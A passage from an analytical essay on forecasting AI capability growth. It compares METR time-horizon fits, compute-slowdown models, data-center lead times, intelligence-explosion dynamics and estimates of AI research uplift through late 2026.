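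A logarithmic scale suits these data better. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, the times people need for a task are roughly log-normal, so they vary by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes. The uncertainty in the horizons is also a matter of factors. For Claude Opus 4.5, the interval runs from the estimate divided by about 2.7 to the estimate multiplied by about 4.2. A curve that passes within five minutes of horizons this uncertain is partly fitting noise.

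The logarithmic fit gives full weight to the oldest and crudest measurements, which is a weakness. METR couldn't run GPT-2 on most of its tasks and scored it as zero on them, but found that removing those scores made a negligible difference.

METR gives two reasons for rejecting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign of the growth slowing, and when a fit uses only the left side of an S-curve, small changes in the data can lead to very different ceilings. The first reason is weak on its own, because an S-curve well below its midpoint also shows almost no slowing. The second is strong, and the two groups' opposite midpoints illustrate it.

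But METR's first reason does count against a midpoint in the past. At the midpoint of a logistic curve, the growth rate has fallen to half its original value, so the doubling time is twice as long as at the start. If AI had passed its midpoint in June 2025, each doubling of the time horizon since then should have taken longer than the one before. Instead, doublings have taken about four months or a little less.

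### The fit against later measurements

Ge and colleagues give no figure for the ceiling, but their midpoint of June 2025 implies one. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 137 minutes. If horizons were doubling every four to seven months at the time, the curve had reached roughly 95 to 115 minutes by the midpoint. The midpoint is half the ceiling, which puts the ceiling at between three and four hours.

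The paper is dated 9 February 2026, but METR had already published a higher figure in December 2025, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That measurement was largely inconclusive because its confidence interval extended well below three hours. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at five to six hours, and the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours. A cautious reader in February could therefore still have defended the fit, but only barely. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. By November the leading models had reached about 40 hours, around seven times the adjusted ceiling.

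The measurements are uncertain, but the errors are too small to make the estimated ceiling credible. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its horizon estimates by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. At four months per doubling, 20% is about five weeks of progress. METR added that its results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved more of its tasks. An error of this kind distorts the newest part of the curve, which has the most influence on a fit in minutes.

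Another known bias makes AI progress look slower than it is. METR estimates a task's length from the times of the people who completed it, but on long tasks, often more than half of the human attempts fail. Leaving out the failures probably underestimates the length of the longest tasks, and therefore the horizons of the best models. METR noted in its original paper that this may understate the rate of improvement.

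Ge and colleagues' second model does better, but not by much. It treats the time horizon as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fitted midpoint is 21 November 2024 for base models, shortly after the first reasoning models came out, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, the gains from scaling up base models had begun to shrink, and reasoning kept the total growing.

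This model's forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. The exponential would have reached about seven hours by that date. A reasoning curve at its midpoint can at most double, and the base models had little left to add, so the plateau would be roughly 13 hours, or 20 on the newer tasks. The leading models have since reached about twice that. The seven-month exponential was also far too low, because growth had sped up in 2024.

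The single curve's midpoint falls five and a half months before the last data point, and the reasoning curve's falls six and a half months after it. Sandberg and colleagues warned about midpoints this close to the end of the data. The researchers later turned the paper into a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* still claims that the midpoint has passed.

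The reanalysis in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reached a less committal conclusion, which has held up better. It fitted four models to METR's newer data. All four matched the data equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The standard exponential gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a calculated range of 3.7 to 5.1, and the writer warned that the true uncertainty was wider.

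### What survives of the argument

Ge and colleagues wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own. One part of their argument, which doesn't depend on their dates, is a proof that if ability is the product of a fixed set of S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints, it grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly, and finally levels off. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its parts, so the product's growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. If four techniques grow equally fast, the total rate falls from four units to three, two, one and zero as they flatten in turn, so steady growth needs new techniques to replace the old ones.

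Anyone who extends METR's trend is therefore betting that breakthroughs will keep coming about as often as before. Ge and colleagues grant that the bet is reasonable, since breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but nothing guarantees that this pace will continue. They also say that only knowledge of the field, not the data, can settle the question.

However, the number of breakthroughs depends on how finely a forecaster divides up progress. Ge and colleagues use two components and say that one could split them further, into data, training methods and model design. With two components, growth seems to depend on one big discovery every few years, but with 50 small ones it looks smooth, no event stands out as a breakthrough, and losing any one source hardly matters. Epoch AI's comparison of curves found a jump and a steeper line for reasoning models, which is evidence of at least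 one large event. It can't show whether the next gains will come in one piece or in many.

### Inferring a ceiling from a shortfall

A forecaster can work out what ceiling a shortfall would imply if saturation were the cause. Suppose the forecast is a plain exponential and the real quantity follows a logistic curve that starts at the same speed. Then the pace in the latest period is

pace = 1 − y/L.

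A pace of 0.65 puts the quantity at 35% of its ceiling, with about one and a half doublings left.

The first grading of *AI 2027* put the time horizon's pace at 0.66 relative to the graph that many readers had seen. If saturation explained the whole slowdown, the ceiling would be near 15 hours, about three times the level of Claude Opus 4.5. This estimate is rough, because 0.66 is an average over nine months and the scenario's curve was steeper than an exponential. The same formula predicts that after one more doubling, at around ten hours, the pace would fall to about a third, whereas a time stretch would have left it at 0.66. The horizon passed ten hours within three months, with no sign of the doublings slowing, so the data quickly ruled out a ceiling that low. This kind of check is easy, but it can only reject a nearby ceiling. If AI is at 5% of its ceiling, the formula gives a pace of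 0.95, which no grading can distinguish from 1.

A shortfall is very weak evidence of saturation unless the forecaster knows something else about the ceiling. The ceiling is clearest on a test with a fixed maximum score, such as a benchmark. In Ho and colleagues' formula, if one more unit of ability takes a model from 50% to 73%, the next three units take it to 88%, 95% and 98%. The score flattens near its maximum even though ability grows at a constant rate.

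Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that forecasts become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. They trust it only when the ceiling comes from independent evidence, such as the size of a population, because a ceiling taken from the fitted curve makes the rule circular.

The time horizon has no such maximum, which is one reason METR chose it. Human ability isn't an obvious ceiling either. When METR applied its method to the people who had attempted its tasks, their horizon was only about an hour and a half, partly because METR's payment scheme encouraged them to give up early. AI models passed that figure in 2025, and their progress didn't slow down.

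A physical limit is the other good reason to expect saturation. Heat was such a limit for clock speed, and engineers could calculate how it would grow as chips shrank, though they misjudged when it would become limiting. Nobody has a comparable formula for the ability of AI systems. The known limits apply to the inputs, mainly chips and electricity, and forecasters can estimate those limits without fitting an S-curve to benchmark results.

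## Models that tie AI progress to computing power

Limits on chips and electricity matter to forecasts if AI's ability depends on the computing power, or compute, that companies have put into it rather than on the date. AI then reaches each level of ability when compute reaches the required amount. Stretching the whole forecast by one factor is right only if compute grows at a constant fraction of the expected rate from the start. If compute grows on schedule for two years and then slows, AI progress does too. Wright's law similarly relates a product's cost to how much of it has been produced, not to the date.

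Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) applied this idea to METR's time horizon in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. The horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. They doubted that compute could keep growing so fast through 2030, so they asked how much a slowdown would delay AI.

### From compute to time horizon

Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the efficiency A of the algorithms:

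Y = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas rather than to train the final model. The constants λ and β measure how much extra experiments help and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experimental compute stayed the same, this ratio would fall as algorithms improved, and progress would slow. The ratio stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, so the growth rate of algorithms settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

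Growth rates measured in logarithms add up, so effective compute grows at the rate of C plus the rate of A. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E).

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute R, so that both grow as fast as R:

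growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R.

The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon.

They estimate γ at about 0.454, which means that a tenfold increase in training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. For OpenAI they use a λ/β of 0.95, so the horizon should grow about 0.89 times (0.454 × 1.95) as fast as research compute. This roughly matches OpenAI's record, in which compute and model horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

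The proportionality leaves out a short transition. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that A adds up all the experiments run so far. That sum equals about nine months of experiments at the current rate if compute quadruples every year, and about 17 months if it doubles every year. Researchers in the slower world have thus run twice as many experiments by the time they reach the same level of compute, which makes the horizon about 37% longer and slightly reduces the effect of a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the transition because they expect it to take only months at current growth rates.

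### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ little except in scale. They estimated Qwen's horizons from its benchmark scores and ran Llama on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

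The fit gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level but used a single slope for all 30 data points. That slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for starting levels, across about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The largest models did worse than the line predicts. Whitfill and colleagues think the way Meta trained Llama may explain this. Meta used the same text for all three sizes, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and training a model that is too large for its text wastes some compute. Among the leading models in METR's data, training text probably grew more closely with model size. So for each model, the researchers calculated the least compute that could have reached the same training error. With this adjustment, the shared slope explained 94.9%.

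A curve that bends downward, which has one more parameter, did better still, at 97.2%. If the bend is real, each further tenfold increase in compute adds less than the last. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families.

They also used the slope to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, which is close to earlier estimates. But the 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement only weakly supports the model.

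### Why later milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterward.

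If computing power grows more slowly, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach that horizon seven years later than the old trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come only two years later.

The delays differ because only the doublings after the slowdown take longer. A working month is about four working weeks, so going from a one-week to a one-month horizon takes two doublings, which would take 14 months on the old trend. The forecast delays the one-month horizon by two years more than the one-week horizon, so each of these doublings takes about 19 months instead of seven. An agent's horizon is also shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, so AI reaches any given task length later at 80%, and more of the doublings happen during the slow period.

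If the bend in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer. With the curved version of the model, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two, because the remaining doublings need more compute while compute is growing slowly.

In a simpler case, a forecaster expects the time horizon to double eight times, once every six months, for a total of 48 months. Compute grows as expected through the fourth doubling, then its growth rate halves, so each of the last four doublings takes 12 months.

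| Doublings completed | Planned month | Actual month | Delay | Pace multiplier since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | none | 1.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 36 | 6 months | 0.83 |
| 6 | 36 | 48 | 12 months | 0.75 |
| 7 | 42 | 60 | 18 months | 0.70 |
| 8 | 48 | 72 | 24 months | 0.67 |

The multiplier is exactly 1 for the first two years, but the last doubling comes in month 72, two years late. Even perfectly accurate grading during those first two years could not reveal the delay. A grader who measured a multiplier of 0.83 in month 36 and stretched the forecast to match would expect the last doubling in month 58, still 14 months too early.

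She could have seen the slowdown coming by looking at compute. Companies plan chips and buildings years ahead, so a forecaster can often see their growth slowing before AI progress slows. The AI Futures Project allowed for this in its dates for *AI 2027*.

### Longer lead times

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth will slow because the more compute a company wants, the longer it has to wait to get it.

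| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to do | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data center or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | build a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

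That comes to about one extra year for each tenfold increase in compute. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand perhaps tenfold at a time and wait for the returns on each step before paying for the next, so a longer wait for chips also delays the evidence investors need. Lead times wouldn't matter much if investors ordered everything at once.

By one estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. With longer lead times, the expected date is 2035.

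The argument concerns a company's whole stock of compute. Edelman and Ho thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies moved chips from other uses. They also acknowledged that the effect might be half as large as they estimated. Elon Musk's company xAI had built its Colossus data center in 122 days, while such sites typically take one to two years.

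### Compute growth in late 2026

A year later, growth in the leading companies' compute hasn't slowed. OpenAI's data centers drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending is growing even faster, fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

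The money comes from revenue and very large investors, and both have grown. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year. This weakens the part of the lead-time argument about cautious investors, because they now have far more evidence that AI sells. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Such spending can't outgrow income indefinitely. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that quarter.

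Data center construction has also been faster than Edelman and Ho assumed. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build data centers that use a gigawatt of power, the output of a large power station, in two years or less.

Other signs favor the lead-time argument. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Companies added 25 gigawatts of planned data centers in the last quarter of 2025, about half as much as in the quarter before, according to a count by the research firm Wood Mackenzie cited in Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026). Capacity under construction in North America's main markets also fell slightly over 2025. But both data center figures predate most of the 2026 spending, and one quarter's plans are a noisy measure.

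The construction schedules are more informative because they extend into 2028. Since August 2024, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, another of Musk's data centers, to take the record in July 2026 with the equivalent of 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. No site on its list passes that until October 2027, and the largest one planned for January 2028 has the equivalent of 3.7 million. On that schedule, the record doubles about every ten months. An unannounced site could still beat the schedule, as the first Colossus did. Companies can train a model across several sites, so the single-site record is only a rough guide to the compute available for training.

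### When the slowdown might come

The leading AI companies have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. It found some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it was not statistically significant.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts their combined share at 15% to 20% at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Continued quadrupling would require capital spending to more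 than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion, which the writer thinks is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

If the growth in the companies' computing power fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the time horizon in Whitfill and colleagues' model would grow about two-thirds as fast as before. This shift to slower growth would be some years away, so it wouldn't show up in any grading of AI forecasts done now.

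OpenAI's spending plans suggest an earlier date. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and that a July company presentation put compute and infrastructure at $856 billion. If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026 and then increases its spending by a constant percentage each year, it would need growth of about 65% a year to reach a total of $856 billion by the end of 2030. Chips get roughly 30% more cost-effective each year, so OpenAI's compute would slightly more than double each year, whereas it quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that slows the horizon's growth to about 55% of its previous speed.

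With the February total, the same calculation gives 46%, so the extra $256 billion reduces the slowdown but doesn't remove it. Stan notes that the two totals may not cover the same things. The worked example, in which compute growth halves after two years on schedule, is therefore close to what OpenAI projects. The date of the change is less certain than its size. OpenAI also expects its data centers to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, which would keep growth fast for another year and make it slower later.

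Progress could also slow without any drop in total compute if training runs stopped getting longer. Epoch AI found that leading companies have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs make little economic sense. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If that contribution disappeared while experimental compute kept growing as before, the formula with a λ/β of 0.95 would give a horizon growth rate 83% as high as before.

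The formula leaves out the chips that companies need to run their models for customers, which reduce the share of compute left for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Its total compute quadrupled in 2025, but if research had two-thirds in 2024, research compute only tripled. The pressure on research's share has probably increased since. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

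### Gains that came without extra compute

Whitfill and colleagues derived their result from two steady growth rates, but the time horizon now doubles about every four months, or slightly less, instead of every seven. For compute alone to explain this, its growth would have had to rise from about fourfold to about elevenfold a year, but OpenAI's compute growth stayed near fourfold.

Each main GPT model before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 broke this pattern, although it was the leading model when it came out. GPT-4.5, a very large model from earlier in 2025, had been a disappointment. Companies seem to have got more out of the compute they already had, mainly by moving some of it to reinforcement learning.

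The effect of a compute slowdown now depends on where the extra speed comes from. The horizon used to double 1.7 times a year and now doubles about three times. If the added doublings also depend on compute, halving compute growth still halves the horizon's growth. If they come from something else, halving compute growth removes only half of the original 1.7 doublings, and the horizon still doubles about 2.1 times a year, or 0.71 of its current pace. If they come from a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, the extra speed will disappear whatever happens to compute. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes this last argument and estimates that the gain would move the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

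That estimate now looks too low. On the seven-month trend, the horizon would have gone from GPT-5's two and a quarter hours in August 2025 to a working week around the start of 2028. AI reached a working week in November 2026, more than a year earlier than that trend predicted and about three years earlier than the slowed forecast. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a working month would follow in mid-2027. The model's dates for the early milestones were far too late, but its explanation of uneven delays still applies. The model now implies smaller delays than Whitfill and colleagues calculated, because AI is completing more of the doublings before compute is due to slow down.

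The model also assumes that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues say this assumption is contestable and rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. They tested a version in which human researchers contribute too, using an estimate that labor accounts for about two-thirds of the input to algorithmic progress at OpenAI. With the research staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

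The difference is small because the staff grows slowly. If AI agents did enough research to make the effective workforce grow tenfold a year while compute quadrupled annually, the same formula would give a cut of only about 28%. Forecasters who expect AI to do much of the research should therefore stretch their dates less for a given slowdown in compute.

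## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

A bigger problem for a time stretch is that forecasters measure a pace multiplier while people still do most of the research, and the stretch then applies it to months when AI does most of the research.

If one factor slows every rate, the slowdown is an exact time stretch, even when AI speeds up AI research. But a speed multiplier measured early mostly reflects how fast people work. Suppose a forecaster expects human researchers to add one unit of progress a month, and AI to add 0.1 units a month for each unit already reached. Progress then reaches 30 units in month 14, when AI is contributing three times as much as people. In the table below, people work at 65% of the expected speed, and only AI's contribution varies.

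| AI's contribution | Pace multiplier in month 3 | 30 units reached in |
|---|---|---|
| as forecast | 0.68 | month 17 |
| 65% of forecast | 0.65 | month 21 |
| 30% of forecast | 0.62 | month 29 |

Only the middle row is a true time stretch. The three multipliers in month 3 lie within 0.06 of each other, which is less than the 0.08 range that different ways of averaging alone produced in the first grading of *AI 2027*. A year's difference in the outcome therefore could not be detected at that point.

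### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's dates, includes this feedback. As effective compute rises in the model, AI gets better at coding and at judging which experiments are worth running, so research speeds up and effective compute rises faster.

To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters also need to know how much effective compute it requires. At first they estimated this from time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In August 2026 they added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, and they trust the uplift method most.

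The uplift method has a simple version that anyone can work through by hand. If the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, doubles every D months, the wait until some higher uplift is

months = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

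All three numbers are uncertain, and errors in them have different effects. The table shows the wait for an uplift of 5 (an intermediate step) and for the Automated Coder.

| Assumption | Months to an uplift of 5 | Months to the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's figures | 10 | 21 |
| Present uplift is 1.5 | 15 | 26 |
| Present uplift is 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Gain doubles every 7.5 months | 15 | 32 |
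| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 7 | 15 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 10 | 25 |

An error in the present uplift shifts every later date by the same number of months, which is a fixed delay or lead. Each halving of the present gain delays those dates by one doubling time. An error in the doubling time multiplies the wait for every milestone by the same factor, which is a time stretch. An error in the target changes only the date of the last milestone.

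A forecaster who learns only that it took 15 months to reach an uplift of 5 can't tell whether the estimate of present uplift was too high or the assumed doubling time was too short. The two explanations lead to forecasts for the arrival of the Automated Coder that differ by almost six months.

The starting value could be quite far off. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of a range from one of METR's studies, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift. With a starting uplift of 1.04, the Automated Coder takes 8.9 doublings and arrives 23 months later than with an uplift of 2. This delay is very large but fixed, so stretching the forecast would be the wrong correction.

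The simple version assumes a constant doubling time. In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches the Automated Coder, and the growth of computing power and research staff also matters. The target is 32 in the middle case. Kokotajlo lowered it to 20, partly because AI may replace people even if it does some coding tasks less efficiently than they do.

AI's help is also hard to separate from the base speed. Until August, the forecasters assumed that AI was progressing at the speed people would have achieved alone. Once AI contributes noticeably, that assumption counts its help twice, first in the measured trend and again in the model's feedback, making the forecast dates too early. Stretching a scenario can also count part of the help twice, if AI has already raised the measured multiplier and the scenario has its own acceleration.

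The same update slowed the model's takeoff. The forecasters had ignored that better algorithms improve AI only once a company has trained a new model with them. Halstead also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the simulated histories, to allow for research steps that nobody can speed up.

### How fast one generation can build the next

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asks what shape progress takes when AI systems build their successors. The time it takes to build each new model is central to his analysis.

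Many models of this process use the equation

dA/dt = k × A^r,

where A is AI's ability and r measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite at a finite date, which Ord calls singular growth. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but such curves can be a good description for a while.

Ord objects that the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. A company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that growth is singular only if ability rises without limit over successive generations and the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite period. If every generation takes at least a day, growth can be extremely fast but never singular, however large the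 improvements are.

Suppose each generation doubles AI's ability. The first takes six months, and each one after that takes 20% less time than the last. If generations could keep getting shorter without limit, infinitely many would be finished by month 30. But if no generation can take less than a month, the ninth ends in month 26, and from then on ability doubles once a month.

Ord thinks a minimum generation time is likely, because some steps need a certain amount of time however clever the researcher is. He expects an intelligence explosion to go through four phases:

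- Exponential growth at the speed of human research.
- Faster than exponential growth, as AI takes over the work and generation times fall.
- Exponential growth again, but much faster, once generation times reach their minimum.
- Flattening, as ability approaches a ceiling.

A pace multiplier measured in the first phase describes human research. The length of the second phase depends on how quickly generation times fall, the speed of the third depends on the minimum generation time, and the fourth depends on the ceiling. Forecasters can get any of these wrong while their early forecasts look perfect. In the example, if the minimum is three months instead of one, the first four generations arrive on schedule, and the multiplier stays at 1 for almost 18 months. After that, ability never doubles faster than once every three months.

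It is also possible to mistake a fixed delay for a time stretch. If the first generation takes 12 months instead of six and the others shrink by 20% as before, progress runs at half the speed of the original forecast through the ninth generation, which ends in month 52. A stretched forecast would have ability doubling every two months after that. But if training can still take as little as one month, generations keep getting shorter, and three generations later AI is progressing at the full speed of the original forecast. The early slowdown becomes a fixed delay of about 27 months.

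Ord also warns that early data can't show whether growth will become singular, because it covers only a limited range. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% fit both a curve that eventually becomes vertical and one that never does. He suggests that regulators ask companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The simplest case in Ord's paper is a uniform speedup, the reverse of a time stretch. If AI made all research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would happen every year, but the curve of progress would keep its shape. Ord thinks even this could be dangerous.

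### Coding is only part of research

The feedback depends on how much faster research gets, and researchers do more than write code. They also choose questions, interpret and discuss results, and wait for experiments. If these tasks can't replace each other, speeding up only one of them has a limited effect. A researcher who spends half of each week coding and half on other necessary work can get at most twice as much done, even if coding takes no time.

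The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At 0, the two have to come in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At higher values, more of one can make up for less of the other.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied this idea to Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He asked how much more research that represents, assuming researchers used to spend half their time coding and now divide their time in the most useful way.

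The table's second column gives the research speedup if AI makes coding 20 times as fast, Kokotajlo's target for the Automated Coder. The other columns show what the eightfold increase in code implies.

| Elasticity | Research speedup from 20 times faster coding | Coding speedup implied by 8 times more code | Share of time now spent coding | Implied research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | impossible | | |
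| 0.5 | 2.7 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The second column varies more than fivefold, so knowing that AI makes coding 20 times faster isn't enough to predict how much it speeds up research. The last column barely varies. When other work is the bottleneck, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must speed up coding much more for them to produce eight times as much code. When coding can replace other work, they code nearly all the time, so a smaller speedup is enough. Kwa therefore prefers to estimate research uplift from how much code people produce rather than from how much faster they write it.

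On these assumptions, the increase also rules out the strictest bottleneck, an elasticity of 0, because researchers would then never have had a use for more than twice as much code.

Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusion that research uplift is probably above 2, mainly because lines of code are a poor measure of useful code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range gives a 4.4-fold real increase in code and lowers research uplift to about 2.1. Nate Rush, also at METR, argued that perhaps half of the new code also has very little value, which would leave about 2.5 times as much real code and a research uplift of about 1.6.

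Kwa grants that people may also spend more time coding because it has become more fun, and a commenter added that companies may reward code because it is easy to count. Much of Anthropic's new code may also improve products without advancing research. One developer who works with AI agents reported that product ideas are now the bottleneck, since the team can test ideas more easily but finds good ones about as often as before.

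Kwa's best reply is that a switch to wordier, AI-written code can't explain much of the rise after the end of 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level at that point, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

The same figures give a rough growth rate. At an elasticity of 1, research uplift is the square root of the increase in code, so it rose from 1.6 to 2.4 to 2.8. The gain over 1 doubled in a little over two months during the first interval, but at the second interval's rate it would have taken eight months to double. A doubling time from either quarter alone would be close to useless. Kokotajlo's five months lies between the two.

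Faster researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ryan Greenblatt suggests that research speed grows roughly as labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, multiplying labour by 2.8 makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling research speed takes 3.5 times the labour.

Another bottleneck might be judgement. Anthropic reports that its Claude models can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but are still far behind at choosing goals. If that gap closes more slowly than the others, the effect on a forecast is a bottleneck lag. Progress would speed up as AI took over the coding, level off at a moderately faster pace, and speed up again only when AI could do the rest. A forecast that extrapolated the first acceleration would then fall behind again.

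### What trials and staff surveys show

The most rigorous way to measure how much AI speeds up developers is a randomized trial, in which each task is randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, developers were about 20% slower with AI, but afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Inexperience with the tools may explain some of the slowdown, but the developers' misjudgment makes later surveys, which rely on such estimates, hard to trust.

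METR's next study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. Developers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part, since they would have had to do some tasks without it. The trials may therefore increasingly understate uplift as AI improves. They also tested publicly available tools, which trail the models companies use internally.

Anthropic's staff surveys have the opposite bias. According to an online thread that wunan quotes on LessWrong, power users of one model reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean of more than 3, so some of them must have given very high figures. The thread's writer suspected that the figures were inflated. In a survey about Claude Opus 4.6, 16 employees reported an average of about 2.5.

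METR (2026) reviewed how Anthropic used such a survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence either way because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and poorly framed questions, and because people are bad at estimating their own uplift. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was low, based on other evidence.

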